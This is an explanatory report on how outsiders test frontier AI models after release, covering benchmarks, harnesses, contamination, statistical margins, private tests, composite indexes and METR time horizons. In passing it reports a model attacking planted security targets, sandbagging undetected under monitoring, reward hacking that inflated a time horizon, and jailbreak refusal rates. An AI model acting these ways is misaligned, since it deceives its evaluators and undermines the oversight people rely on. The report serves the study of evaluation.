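# What the Public Can Learn About Frontier AI Models by Testing Them After Release

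## What outsiders can test once a model is released

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day, such as OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models. Their developers test them before release and publish some of the results. Once a model is on sale, people outside the company can also test it by giving it standard problems, trying it on their own work, or studying what happens to the people who use it. Governments, journalists and buyers want this evidence because it does not come from the seller. But an outsider usually tests a product that has filters and limits built around the model, and it can behave quite differently from the model itself.

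### From training to retirement

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a convenient model to follow, because the company wrote about it at almost every stage.

Developers save and test versions of a model during training. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that internal tests of Astra, which was still unreleased in early August 2026, led the company to conclude that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of cyber capability. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rulebook for dangerous capabilities, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a high-level goal. OpenAI paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, and said that government agencies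 and selected safety organisations would test the model. The public could not yet test Astra and had only the announcement to rely on.

OpenAI's staff used Astra before any customer did, and this internal deployment carried its own risks. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI concedes that a model with advanced cyber skills could do harm without any malicious user, during development as well as after release. The company therefore required Astra models to pass alignment evaluations (tests of whether a model keeps to its instructions and limits) before internal use, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the launch. The card also describes a restricted period before staff in general could use the models as coding agents, which write and run code over many steps. Monitors could page a human to stop a job. Outsiders got the model only later and could not test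 any of these measures.

OpenAI designated Astra as Critical on September 1 and launched it on September 3, at first to a limited set of organisations. The aim, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026), was to let businesses address their vulnerabilities. In a restricted release, the chosen partners can test the model, and everyone else can only read what they report. Some of those reports warrant caution. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, quotes the makers of the coding agent Devin, who had already run Astra on their internal benchmark and called the result state-of-the-art, but who were also about to sell a product that used it.

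The restricted phase was short. Hall (2026), in *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra*, reported that Business and Pro subscribers got access a day later, and OpenAI promised access for the other paying tiers and through the API within days. An app such as ChatGPT suits a person who wants to try things one conversation at a time. Most independent measurement starts with the API, which lets a customer's own software send requests, so a tester can put the same thousand questions to five models under fixed settings.

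The version OpenAI released to the public differs slightly from the one it measured. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra; Claims Lead Over Claude Fable 5.1* reported that the public version refuses advanced cybersecurity requests, such as building a proof-of-concept exploit, and that looser limits are planned for vetted users of a programme named Daybreak. OpenAI notes beside its cyber results that they reflect Daybreak access rather than the default configuration. An ordinary subscriber who tries to reproduce those scores will probably fail, but that would not show that the scores were false.

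OpenAI has not published Astra's weights. Other developers publish theirs, and OpenAI has done so with a smaller model, gpt-oss. Anyone with enough hardware can run a model with published weights, retrain it or remove its refusals, and the developer cannot withdraw it. Many testers still pay hosting companies to run these models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks and collects results, tested several open models through different hosts and got different scores for the same weights, and it found that some hosts cut answers short.

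Companies also retire released models, which limits how long outsiders can test them. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded GPT-6 Astra in November 2026, as InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reported. OpenAI says it usually retires models two generations back, according to a quote in TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model's demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date*. The older GPT-5.6 leaves ChatGPT on December 23, after which outsiders can no longer use the app to check earlier findings about it. Models with published weights can still be tested after their developers retire them.

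### The vocabulary of testing

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. GPQA-Diamond, for example, has 198 science questions with four possible answers each. Scores can vary even on a test this simple. Epoch AI varied the wording of the instructions and the randomness setting for gpt-oss and got average scores between 74% and 80%. With 198 questions, a score near 77% has a standard error of about three percentage points, so differences of that size may well be noise.

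The harness is the software around a model during a test, which supplies its prompts, tools and memory and sets its retries and limits. Retrying failed actions may let a model finish a long task that it otherwise never completes. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of programming tasks, Epoch AI found that changing only the harness shifted GPT-5's result by up to 11% and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model, by up to 15%. Two published scores on the same benchmark may therefore not be comparable.

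Elicitation means drawing out the best performance a model can give. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a cyber test by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body. When the institute raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write), performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the larger budget. A tester who stops at such a budget has therefore found only a lower bound on what the model can do. This is true even though OpenAI has an interest in saying so, since weak elicitation makes its models look worse.

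Contamination means that a model met the test questions or answers in training, or can look them up during the test. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI distrusted the result, so it built a second set from 20 more recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also used two flaws that nobody had reported. This is fairly good evidence that the perfect score did not come from memory alone.

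Safeguards are the refusal training, filters and monitors that stop a model from giving certain help. One example is Astra's refusal to build a proof-of-concept exploit for an ordinary customer. A classifier is a separate system that screens requests or answers and blocks the ones it flags, so a request for attack code can fail even when the model would have complied. OpenAI also runs classifiers over Astra's reasoning and actions, and warns that they may halt legitimate work, including long agent tasks with no obvious link to security. When this happens through the API, the task simply stops, and a benchmark run can stop the same way.

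Testers also differ in how far into a model they can see. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, use three terms that have become common:

| Access | What the tester gets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs only | Asking a model 198 questions and marking the answers |
| Grey-box | Some internal signals as well | Reading the probability the model gave to each possible next word |
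| White-box | The full model, including weights and fine-tuning (further training on chosen data) | Retraining a model to see whether a hidden ability comes out |

The boundaries between these categories are somewhat blurred. Charnock and colleagues count some fine-tuning as grey-box, for instance. Black-box access also varies, which matters more here. A developer may let an evaluator query a model before release with its classifiers off, query a version without refusal training, or see the model's raw reasoning, all of which still count as black-box access. Customers get the most basic kind, with the safeguards on. Charnock and colleagues argue that testers confined to the commercial product cannot evaluate a model reliably, because guardrails can hide its full capabilities and request limits may leave too little data for firm statistical conclusions.

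### Four different questions

One test can't settle whether a model is dangerous. That question combines at least four others, and each has a different answer for Astra.

Capability is what a model can do. In expert-led tests, Astra broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying machine. OpenAI's Critical label applies only to capability, and it assumes the right tools and access.

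Outsiders can test what a model tends to do as well as what it can do, since a model may be able to attack a server but never try. OpenAI gave Astra some of its hardest hacking tasks in a simulation with tempting targets planted nearby, to see whether it would go after the surrounding security systems instead of the task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of tests and Astra in none. Such figures depend on the set-up, and the launch announcement gives Sol 48% on a test it describes in much the same terms. Six days after the launch, OpenAI expanded the limitations in its system card to say that the absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings. Methods for testing tendencies are also the weakest, and OpenAI's guidance for outside evaluators expressly leaves open which ones to use.

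Jailbreaks are prompts designed to trick a model into answering requests it would otherwise refuse. On OpenAI's set of jailbreaks for cyber requests, Astra refused 91.5% of the time and Sol 59%. These results measure only one safeguard, the model's own refusals. An attacker using the real product would also face the classifiers, but a determined one would try more than once.

The question of what harm is likely is about risk, which no benchmark measures. Risk depends on who wants to do damage, what they could manage without the model, how many of them get access, and how fast defenders repair their systems. OpenAI judged that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, based on evidence about the other three questions and assumptions about the world. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, describes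 the same order of work, which is to assess the capability, then the mitigations, and then decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

Confusing these questions leads to bad inferences. If the public Astra refuses to write an exploit, the refusal reveals something about its safeguards but not whether the model is able to write one. The perfect ExploitBench score measures capability, so readers can infer very little from it about likely harm. The questions also overlap. OpenAI found that Astra could underperform on purpose without detection when testers pushed it to evade monitoring. If a model did that unprompted, a test meant to measure what it can do would instead measure what it tends to do.

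### Who tests, and who pays

Benchmark organisations such as Epoch AI publish scores for many models side by side, mostly from the same interfaces that customers use. At Astra's launch prices of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, one test run of 100 million tokens would cost between $1,000 and $5,000, before discounts for repeated input. Sponsors sometimes cover these costs. OpenRouter, which resells access to models, paid for the credits in Epoch AI's comparison of hosts, which included models reached through OpenRouter. Epoch AI disclosed the payment and kept editorial control.

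A second group tests for dangerous capabilities and misbehaviour. Since GPT-5, METR, which measures how long a task AI agents can complete, and Apollo Research, which looks for deception, have tested OpenAI models with access to the models' reasoning. Both publish their findings but have more access than customers do. IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that both, along with Transluce and Goodfire, will now get deeper access inside OpenAI, which for Apollo includes some unreleased models. Such testers depend on the developer's permission, however they are funded. The Frontier Model Forum wrote in 2025 that few organisations could do this work rigorously and securely, and that it still lacked sustainable funding.

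Governments fund a third kind of tester. Britain has the AI Security Institute, and the United States has a centre in the Commerce Department, recently renamed CAISSI, with $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget. An Associated Press story, published in Peru by El Comercio as *Crece la preocupación por la seguridad de la IA en EE. UU*, reported that the American centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Both bodies can test models before release, but largely on the companies' terms, and early access that depends on goodwill can evidently be lost. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the American framework for testing hacking skills is voluntary. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that in September the White House sought a US review before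 the British institute tests new OpenAI and Anthropic models.

Academics work on grants and university salaries and mostly pay for access like anyone else, unless they study open weights. Reviewers, from technology journalists to programmers with a newsletter, earn their living from readers, advertising or day jobs, and some get a model early as a favour from its developer. Ordinary users, by far the largest and least systematic group, pay for their own subscriptions. When OpenAI announced the end of GPT-5.6, one user called it the only model usable for cybersecurity research. That might reflect a loss of ability in the newer models, their stricter refusals or one person's habits, and the complaint alone is not enough to determine which.

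Nearly everyone in the last paragraph tests with the same access a customer has, as do the benchmark organisations for most of their work. They see only the model's outputs, with its safeguards on, and only after the company has decided to release it. How much of what matters for risk can they learn that way?

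## Benchmarks run by independent organisations

Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models on a combined score called the Intelligence Index, both publish how they run their benchmarks. A model's score also depends on choices the tester makes, some of which can change the score more than a new generation of model does.

### How a run works

A model's test results can depend on which interface the tester uses to reach it. According to Epoch AI, the Chinese developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents, between its own interface and the generic one that nearly every service offers.

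An open model also needs a host, and Epoch AI considers the choice of host the biggest source of variation in results. Some hosts rejected requests because of traffic limits, and Epoch AI counted these as wrong answers in its experiment. Amazon's service didn't receive the right reasoning-effort setting for gpt-oss when requests came through OpenRouter, so the model performed the same at all three effort levels. Hosts fix such faults over time, but testers want results as soon as a model is released, when the faults are worst. Artificial Analysis (2026) has launched a separate index that compares accuracy across services running the same open model.

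Next, because developers can update the model behind a product name, a careful tester asks the API for a pinned version, which stays the same. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) did this for the closed models they ran in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis.

Reasoning effort often matters much more. This setting controls how much text a model writes to itself before it answers, and customers can often choose it. *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, an October 2026 article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reported that Claude Opus 5.5 gained 23 points on the index between its low and maximum settings, while the cost per task rose from $0.98 to $10.04. At maximum it scored 58, the highest in the article's table. At the low setting it would have ranked next to Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's small model, which scored 36. A score for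 "Opus 5.5" is hard to interpret unless the tester also gives the setting.

The harness also affects scores, most dramatically on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games whose rules the player has to discover. People can solve all of them. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, tested GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 on a standard harness that is the same for every developer's models, and Astra scored 62.7%. It scored 99.9% on another harness, which used OpenAI's features for managing the model's context (the record of the task that a model can see as it works). In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard harness and 100% on the other. The newer model therefore gained 7.6 points on the standard harness, while changing the harness raised the older model's score by 37 points.

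Both of Astra's scores are valid. The lower one is suited to comparisons with other companies' models, and the higher one better indicates what the model can do with software built for it. OpenAI also found that the harness affected performance on its own cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model has to attack in many steps. GPT-5.5 did better when the harness condensed the earlier part of the task and kept what was relevant.

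Epoch AI recommends a simple shared harness for comparing models, and leading commercial tools such as Claude Code for measuring the best a model can do. It warns that tuning a harness to each model makes comparison difficult, because the tester may end up tuning it to the benchmark. OpenAI gives much the same advice and suggests its own Codex as the shared harness for coding agents.

The tester also has to decide when to stop. In the UK AI Security Institute's cyber test, results were still rising at 100 million tokens, so stopping earlier would have produced lower scores. Artificial Analysis allowed 250 steps and at least two hours per task on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of tasks that a model carries out by typing commands. It found that these limits mostly stopped models that were already stuck in a loop. A budget that is generous for one benchmark may be far too small for another, and the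 tester can only find out by raising it.

OpenAI suggests also reporting the expected cost of a success, which is the cost of one attempt divided by the success rate. If each attempt used 100 million tokens at Astra's launch prices, a model with a 5% success rate would cost an attacker $20,000 to $100,000 per success. Plenty of criminal groups could afford that, so a 5% score can look more harmless than it is.

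Models rarely give exactly the same answer twice, so testers repeat the run and average the results. Epoch AI says 8 to 32 runs are usual for a benchmark like GPQA-Diamond. Artificial Analysis attempts each task in its index one to five times, and many of those tasks are much longer than GPQA-Diamond questions.

Scoring also requires judgment. For multiple-choice questions, software searches the answer for a phrase such as "Answer: C" and must also recognise other phrasings. Programming tasks usually come with tests that the new code must pass. Artificial Analysis raised the time limit for running code on SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, from 60 seconds to 300 because it had been failing programs that were correct but slow. It also gives a model zero for an office-automation task if the model breaks any of the task's restrictions, however much of the work it finished. Giving partial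 credit would produce higher scores for the same behaviour.

Another language model often marks free-form answers. When Artificial Analysis (2026) switched to newer marking models in August, scores rose slightly and the rankings stayed largely the same. A model may also give higher marks to work by related models. For the long business projects in its index, Artificial Analysis therefore uses marking models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

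After scoring, someone should read the transcripts, because a model can pass a task without doing it. In METR's test of GPT-5.4, such passes roughly doubled the estimate of the model's time horizon, the length of task (measured in the time a skilled person would need) that it completes at a given success rate. The first estimate was about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in the task or the scoring to get credit. Without those successes, the estimate was about 6 hours. OpenAI reports this case and advises evaluators to review samples in every run. This is sensible advice, but following it takes a lot of work when there are thousands of long transcripts.

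Finally, the tester has to decide how to handle failed runs when publishing results. Artificial Analysis retries a failed request up to 30 times and withholds results affected by persistent faults, although a question that every API blocks can still lower a score. OpenAI once published SWE-bench Verified results for its o3 and o4-mini models that covered only 477 of the 500 tasks because of problems with its infrastructure. The missing 23 tasks are almost 5% of the benchmark, enough to affect a comparison between models with similar scores.

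### How large a lead has to be

Even a faultless run has a margin of error, because a benchmark contains only a small sample of the questions it could contain. Suppose a model answers 93% of GPQA-Diamond's 198 questions correctly, which is 184 questions. The standard error is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the share of correct answers and n the number of questions:

√(0.93 × 0.07 / 198) ≈ 0.018

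That is 1.8 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about twice that far in each direction, from roughly 89% to 97%.

When two models are compared, each score has this error. If both score near 93% and their errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is 1.8 × √2, or about 2.6 points, so a lead must be about five points before chance is an unlikely explanation. Chance could easily produce a lead of one or two points. The benchmark would need about 5,000 questions for a one-point lead to meet the same standard.

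The five-point rule is somewhat too strict, because both models answer the same questions and tend to fail on the same hard ones. A more precise test uses only the questions that exactly one model got right. If there are 12 of these and they split eight to four, the leading model is ahead by two points, but 12 coin tosses would split at least that unevenly 39% of the time. A ten to two split gives a four-point lead, and coin tosses would match or exceed it only 4% of the time. Outsiders can run this test only if the tester publishes each model's result on every question.

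Repeating the test more times averages out the model's own inconsistency, but the benchmark still has the same 198 questions. The newer agentic benchmarks, in which a model works through a task over many steps, are often smaller. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 tasks, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, led it in October with 67%. The standard error of that score could be as high as 5.8 points. IT之家 emphasised the 28% that the open model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored on FrontierCode 2.0, a coding benchmark with 132 tasks. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 25.7%. The standard error is up to 3.9 points for each model, so DeepSeek's lead could easily be due to chance.

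Long leaderboards add to the problem, because the top score usually reflects luck as well as ability. High scores also make the best models hard to tell apart. At 93%, only 14 questions are left to separate them, and a few of those may have faulty answer keys. Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA-Diamond from its index in September for this sort of reason, calling it an exceptional benchmark that models had saturated.

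### Do developers exaggerate their scores?

Independent benchmark runs can expose inflated scores published by developers. Epoch AI checked for this on GPQA-Diamond, using one leading model from each of eight developers, all released between 2023 and 2025.

| Model | Reported score (%) | Epoch AI's score (%) | Difference (points) | Epoch AI's standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 |
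| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 |

Epoch AI divided each difference by its standard error. A result beyond about two would have suggested a real discrepancy, but none went beyond one. It also looked for evidence that developers used the trick of asking the model each question many times and reporting the most common answer, and found none. It concluded that systematic over-estimation is rare.

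That suggests no developer grossly exaggerated its score, but this method would miss a modest exaggeration. The standard error is 2.2 points, so OpenAI could have added four points to GPT-5's score without being caught. Mistral's figure came from an outside evaluator. Of the seven scores that developers reported themselves, six are higher than Epoch AI's, and the average excess over all seven is 1.1 points. Seven coin tosses would split at least that unevenly one time in eight, so this may be chance, or developers may get slightly more out of models they know well. Comparing the results question by question would be much more precise, since both sides presumably used the same 198 questions.

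The result also does not justify conclusions about agentic benchmarks. GPQA-Diamond gives a developer little scope to choose a favourable test setup, whereas on a benchmark such as ARC-AGI-3 a developer can truthfully quote the result from the more favourable harness.

### Leaked answers and broken tasks

Repeating a run can't show that the tasks themselves are flawed. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. The model writes a fix without seeing the tests that will check it. OpenAI assembled the set in 2024 with human reviewers, who were supposed to remove unfair tasks.

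In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of the same benchmark. It examined 138 tasks that models often failed and found that at least 82 of them (59.4%) had tests that rejected correct solutions. Those 82 tasks make up 16% of the benchmark, and the 362 tasks that the audit didn't cover may also have faults. OpenAI also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training, and said that the benchmark had lost its value as a measure of coding ability.

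These faults make each other worse. If a test accepts only one particular fix, a model that remembers it will pass, while a model that works out a different correct fix will fail. An extra point near the top of the table may well reflect better memory.

OpenAI also audited SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor, in 2026. Cloutier and colleagues described SWE-bench Pro as popular but problematic and used the newer DeepSWE instead. They chose recent benchmarks for coding agents to limit how much the models could have memorised.

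During the test, agents with web access can also find the original dataset or a site that has copied parts of it, so Epoch AI says testers have to keep updating a list of blocked sites. A coding task may contain its own answer if the project's history includes the real fix. To detect memorised tasks, OpenAI advises testers to check whether a model can reproduce specific details of a task before it starts work.

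### Private tests

Keeping the tasks secret is the obvious defence against leaks. Artificial Analysis added more private tests in September "to prevent gaming", and in late October it announced version 5 of its index, the first in which most datasets are private (Artificial Analysis, 2026). According to IT之家, tests with private tasks or held-out answers now carry 60% of the index's weight. These include FrontierCode 2.0 and an office-automation test that uses 657 tasks its creator, the software company Zapier, has not published.

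The gap between the leader and the strongest open model grew from 3 points under the previous version to 12 under version 5. However, the 12-point gap was for Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot had not yet released. The best models with published weights, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, trailed by 26 points.

IT之家 argues that the developers of open models had tuned them to public questions, which inflated their scores, and that private questions removed this inflation. This is probably partly right. Cloutier and colleagues point out that developers can train a model on exercises that closely imitate a public benchmark. They also admit that they still prefer Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for their daily work, although the open model Kimi K3 beats it on their chosen benchmarks.

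But the detailed results don't fit the explanation very well. Two of the widest gaps were on benchmarks that Artificial Analysis lists as public, HLE-Diamond (very hard academic questions) and Terminal-Bench-Science (research tasks). Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 37% on HLE-Diamond against 68% for Claude Opus 5.5, and 34% on Terminal-Bench-Science against 63% for GPT-6 Astra. On the private FrontierCode 2.0, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did about as well as Gemini 4 Argon. When Version 5 moved to private data, it also added newer tests and gave more weight to long practical tasks, and either of those changes could have widened the gap. To isolate the effect of secrecy, a tester would have to split one benchmark at random, publish half, and see a year later whether open models had gained more on the published half.

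Private tests may also put open models at a disadvantage because of how the models are hosted. Epoch AI notes that a developer's own API often has weaker data guarantees than outside hosts offer, so a tester with secret questions may prefer an outside host. But outside hosts sometimes cut answers short or apply the wrong settings, which could account for part of a gap on a private benchmark.

Cloutier and colleagues are more optimistic about open models. They found that an open model took 8.5 months to match the first closed reasoning model, OpenAI's o1-preview. With coding agents, it took 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5 and 6 months to match GPT-5.2. These results are compatible with a large gap today, because they measure how long open models took to match the closed models that began each era, and the leading closed models had improved by then.

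The main objection to private tests is that outsiders can't check them. OpenAI was able to audit SWE-bench Verified because it could read the tasks. If a private benchmark had as many broken tests, readers couldn't find out, and the organisation that built it would have little incentive to look for them. Outsiders also can't tell whether the tasks suit one company's models better than another's. The questions become less secret with use, because each run sends them to whoever operates the API, often a developer with a stake in the result.

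Organisations can make private benchmarks partly checkable. Artificial Analysis has published a sample of its private business tasks and the harness it uses to run them, so outsiders can judge the style of the work and look for faults in the software. For CritPt, a set of physics problems, it uses a grading server provided by the benchmark's creators, so it doesn't mark the answers itself. In November it regraded every model after the creators improved the grading. These measures are not as good as open tasks that anyone can inspect, but open tasks leak, and a leaked test isn't much use even if its answer key is perfect. It is probably best to report results on both kinds of task side by side and to be suspicious of any model that does much better on the public ones.

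### How independent the testers are

Artificial Analysis has customers among both the AI labs it ranks and the businesses that use its rankings. Its report for the third quarter of 2025 advertised subscriptions from $3,000 a quarter and invited readers to join "the world's leading AI labs and enterprises" (Artificial Analysis, 2025). Developers also use its results in their publicity. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, which reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had taken first place with 65, describes the company's index as an independent scorecard that both Anthropic and Google cite. None of this shows that the company favours anyone, and a reputation for bias would hurt its business.

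A developer that funds a benchmark may also get access to its problems. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of unpublished mathematics problems, and had access to many of the problems and solutions, although Epoch AI kept some back. Other developers had no such access. Even if OpenAI never trained on the problems it had, it could have used them to see which of its methods worked, so they were not really private for the purpose of comparing OpenAI with its rivals.

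Costs limit what independent testers can find out. The nine tests in version 5 of the index require about 6,250 attempts per model. Most of these are short questions, but the average cost per task among the ten best models ranged from $0.96 for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to $13.04 for Claude Fable 5.1. Testing a model at each extra effort setting requires another run. Citing cost, Epoch AI averaged only four runs per model when it compared hosts, instead of the usual 8 to 32. The models that matter most for risk are often the most expensive to run, so testers have a financial reason to give them fewer attempts and smaller budgets. This tends to make the scores noisier and to understate what the models can do.

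Early access is harder to assess. ARC Prize had results for Astra on the day OpenAI launched it, so it almost certainly tested the model before ordinary customers could. An organisation that depends on launch-day attention has some reason to stay on good terms with developers, for instance by accepting their advice on the harness or giving more prominence to the higher of two scores. ARC Prize published both of Astra's scores and uses the lower one for comparison with other models, as an independent tester should.

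Other people can repeat a public benchmark test once the model is publicly available, so they will probably expose a distorted launch-day score before long. Private benchmarks don't have this protection unless their owners let another organisation run them.

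## Combined scores and task-length measures

Most people who follow AI read rankings and trend lines that combine many benchmark results into one number, rather than reading the results one at a time. Artificial Analysis averages the scores, while Epoch AI uses them to estimate a single underlying ability for each model. METR converts results into a time horizon. These numbers are much easier to use than a table of forty benchmarks, but they depend on choices that are easy to overlook.

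### Averaging the scores

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted average. Version 5.0.1, as Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* sets out, gives a quarter of the weight to each of four categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general. Raschka, who writes about machine learning, lists the category scores of Mistral Large 4, a model from the French company Mistral. They make the arithmetic easy to follow:

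(40.6 + 18.9 + 13.0 + 31.7) / 4 = 26.05

The official total is 26.0, and rounding can explain the difference. The total does not show that the model scored three times as high on knowledge work as on science.

The weights reflect a judgement about which work matters. Artificial Analysis also publishes indexes for particular professions, which give the same tests different weights, according to its *Capability Indexes Methodology*. AA-Briefcase, a set of long business projects, counts for 30% of the finance and accounting index but 15% of the main index. A model's rank can therefore differ between the two indexes even though its test results are the same.

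Some results aren't percentages. AA-Briefcase produces an Elo rating, a scale borrowed from chess that reflects how often one model's work beats another's. Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from the rating and divides by 2,000, so an extra 200 Elo points add 1.5 points to the index. Dividing by 1,000 instead would double that gain to 3 points.

Artificial Analysis also replaces tests that have become too easy, so scores from different versions of the index are not comparable.

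### Estimating an underlying ability

Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, so no single test can track progress for long. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many tests by linking them through the models they have in common. If one model was tested on A and B, and a later model on B and C, their results on B connect A and C. The index uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. A model can be included with as few as four informative scores.

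The method comes from item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives this formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. Epoch AI estimates all three together from the scores. A model's expected score depends on how far its capability is above or below the benchmark's difficulty, and it is 50% when the two are equal. The slope determines how quickly the score changes around that point.

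ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, both have a difficulty of 145.4. ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21, so a model that improves from 140 to 150 on the index should raise its score from 25% to 72%. WeirdML has a slope of 0.08, so the same improvement should raise the model's score only from 39% to 59%.

Epoch AI's index uses an arbitrary scale that fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI scores every other model relative to those two, with a 90% interval. A ten-point gain is meant to represent the same improvement anywhere on the scale. When the index launched, Epoch AI found that five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. Epoch AI refits the whole index as new results arrive, so a model's score can change without new tests of that model.

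The index has an advantage over an average because nobody has to set its weights by hand. But Epoch AI still chooses the benchmarks, and some scores come from developers, who may publish only the flattering ones. Epoch AI adds its own runs and results from independent leaderboards to reduce this bias. It can do less about developers who optimise for well-known benchmarks. It sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. If so, the index understates the lead of closed models. Google DeepMind funded the paper behind the method, although Epoch AI has full rights over the index.

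A single ability score can also miss the skills that worry governments. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may score low on the index despite being very capable in its field. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* adds separate scores for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. The general index contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so Epoch AI added 34 to build the cyber version. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview has a cyber score but no general one, so an official who watched only the general index would not have found it there. The Artificial Analysis index has a similar gap, since none of its nine tests is specifically about hacking or biological weapons.

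### Measuring task length in human time

An ECI of 150 means little to anyone outside the field. METR's time horizon uses a more natural unit, the time a task takes a person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, defined the 50% time horizon as how long people typically take on tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model works on them. A model with a two-hour horizon usually finishes two-hour tasks much faster than a person would.

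According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and times them as they complete each task as quickly as possible. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives very slow attempts less influence than an ordinary average would, and uses estimates where it has no reliable times. It then runs the model on each task several times and records whether each attempt passes.

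The next step is to fit a curve. METR assumes that success falls with the logarithm of task length, so going from one hour to two matters as much as going from eight to sixteen. The formula that METR (2026) gives in a note on its modelling assumptions simplifies to:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the 50% horizon (the value of t at which p is one half), and β sets how steeply p falls as t increases. Setting p to 0.8 and solving for t gives the 80% horizon, h × (1/4)^(1/β). The formula for p is essentially the ECI formula, except that the difficulty of a task comes from timing people.

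Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, is a useful example. METR put its 50% horizon at 11 hours and 59 minutes. Its 80% horizon was about 70 minutes, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which took the figure from METR's data file. These two numbers are enough to recover the slope. Twelve hours is 10.3 times as long as 70 minutes, so:

4^(1/β) = 10.3, and β = ln 4 / ln 10.3 ≈ 0.59

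A four-hour task is one third as long as the 50% horizon, so the expected success rate is:

p = 1 / (1 + (1/3)^0.59) ≈ 0.66

Opus 4.6 should therefore complete about two thirds of its attempts at four-hour tasks. This is an average, and the success rate can differ greatly from task to task. When METR tested GPT-5 on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to that model's horizon, it always passed about a third of them, always failed another third and was inconsistent on the rest, which are the only tasks where trying again helps.

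The same curve gives a horizon of only about one minute at 98% reliability. METR does not trust the curve at that level, and says it would need roughly 300 highly diverse tasks of each length to measure a 99% horizon. But many jobs need reliability this high, and a 12-hour horizon is not evidence that a model has it.

### How firm the numbers are

In its note, METR also reports Opus 4.6's horizons under other reasonable treatments of the data. In one check, METR counted every failure on a task shorter than 15 minutes as a success. In another, it left out the tasks whose text is public. The last column below gives the formula's result for each pair of horizons.

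| Data used | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Expected success on a four-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| All results | 12 h | 70 min | 66% |
| No failures on tasks under 15 minutes | 9 h | Just over 2 h | 68% |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | About 51 min | 59% |

(The 51 minutes follows from a percentage change that METR reports.)

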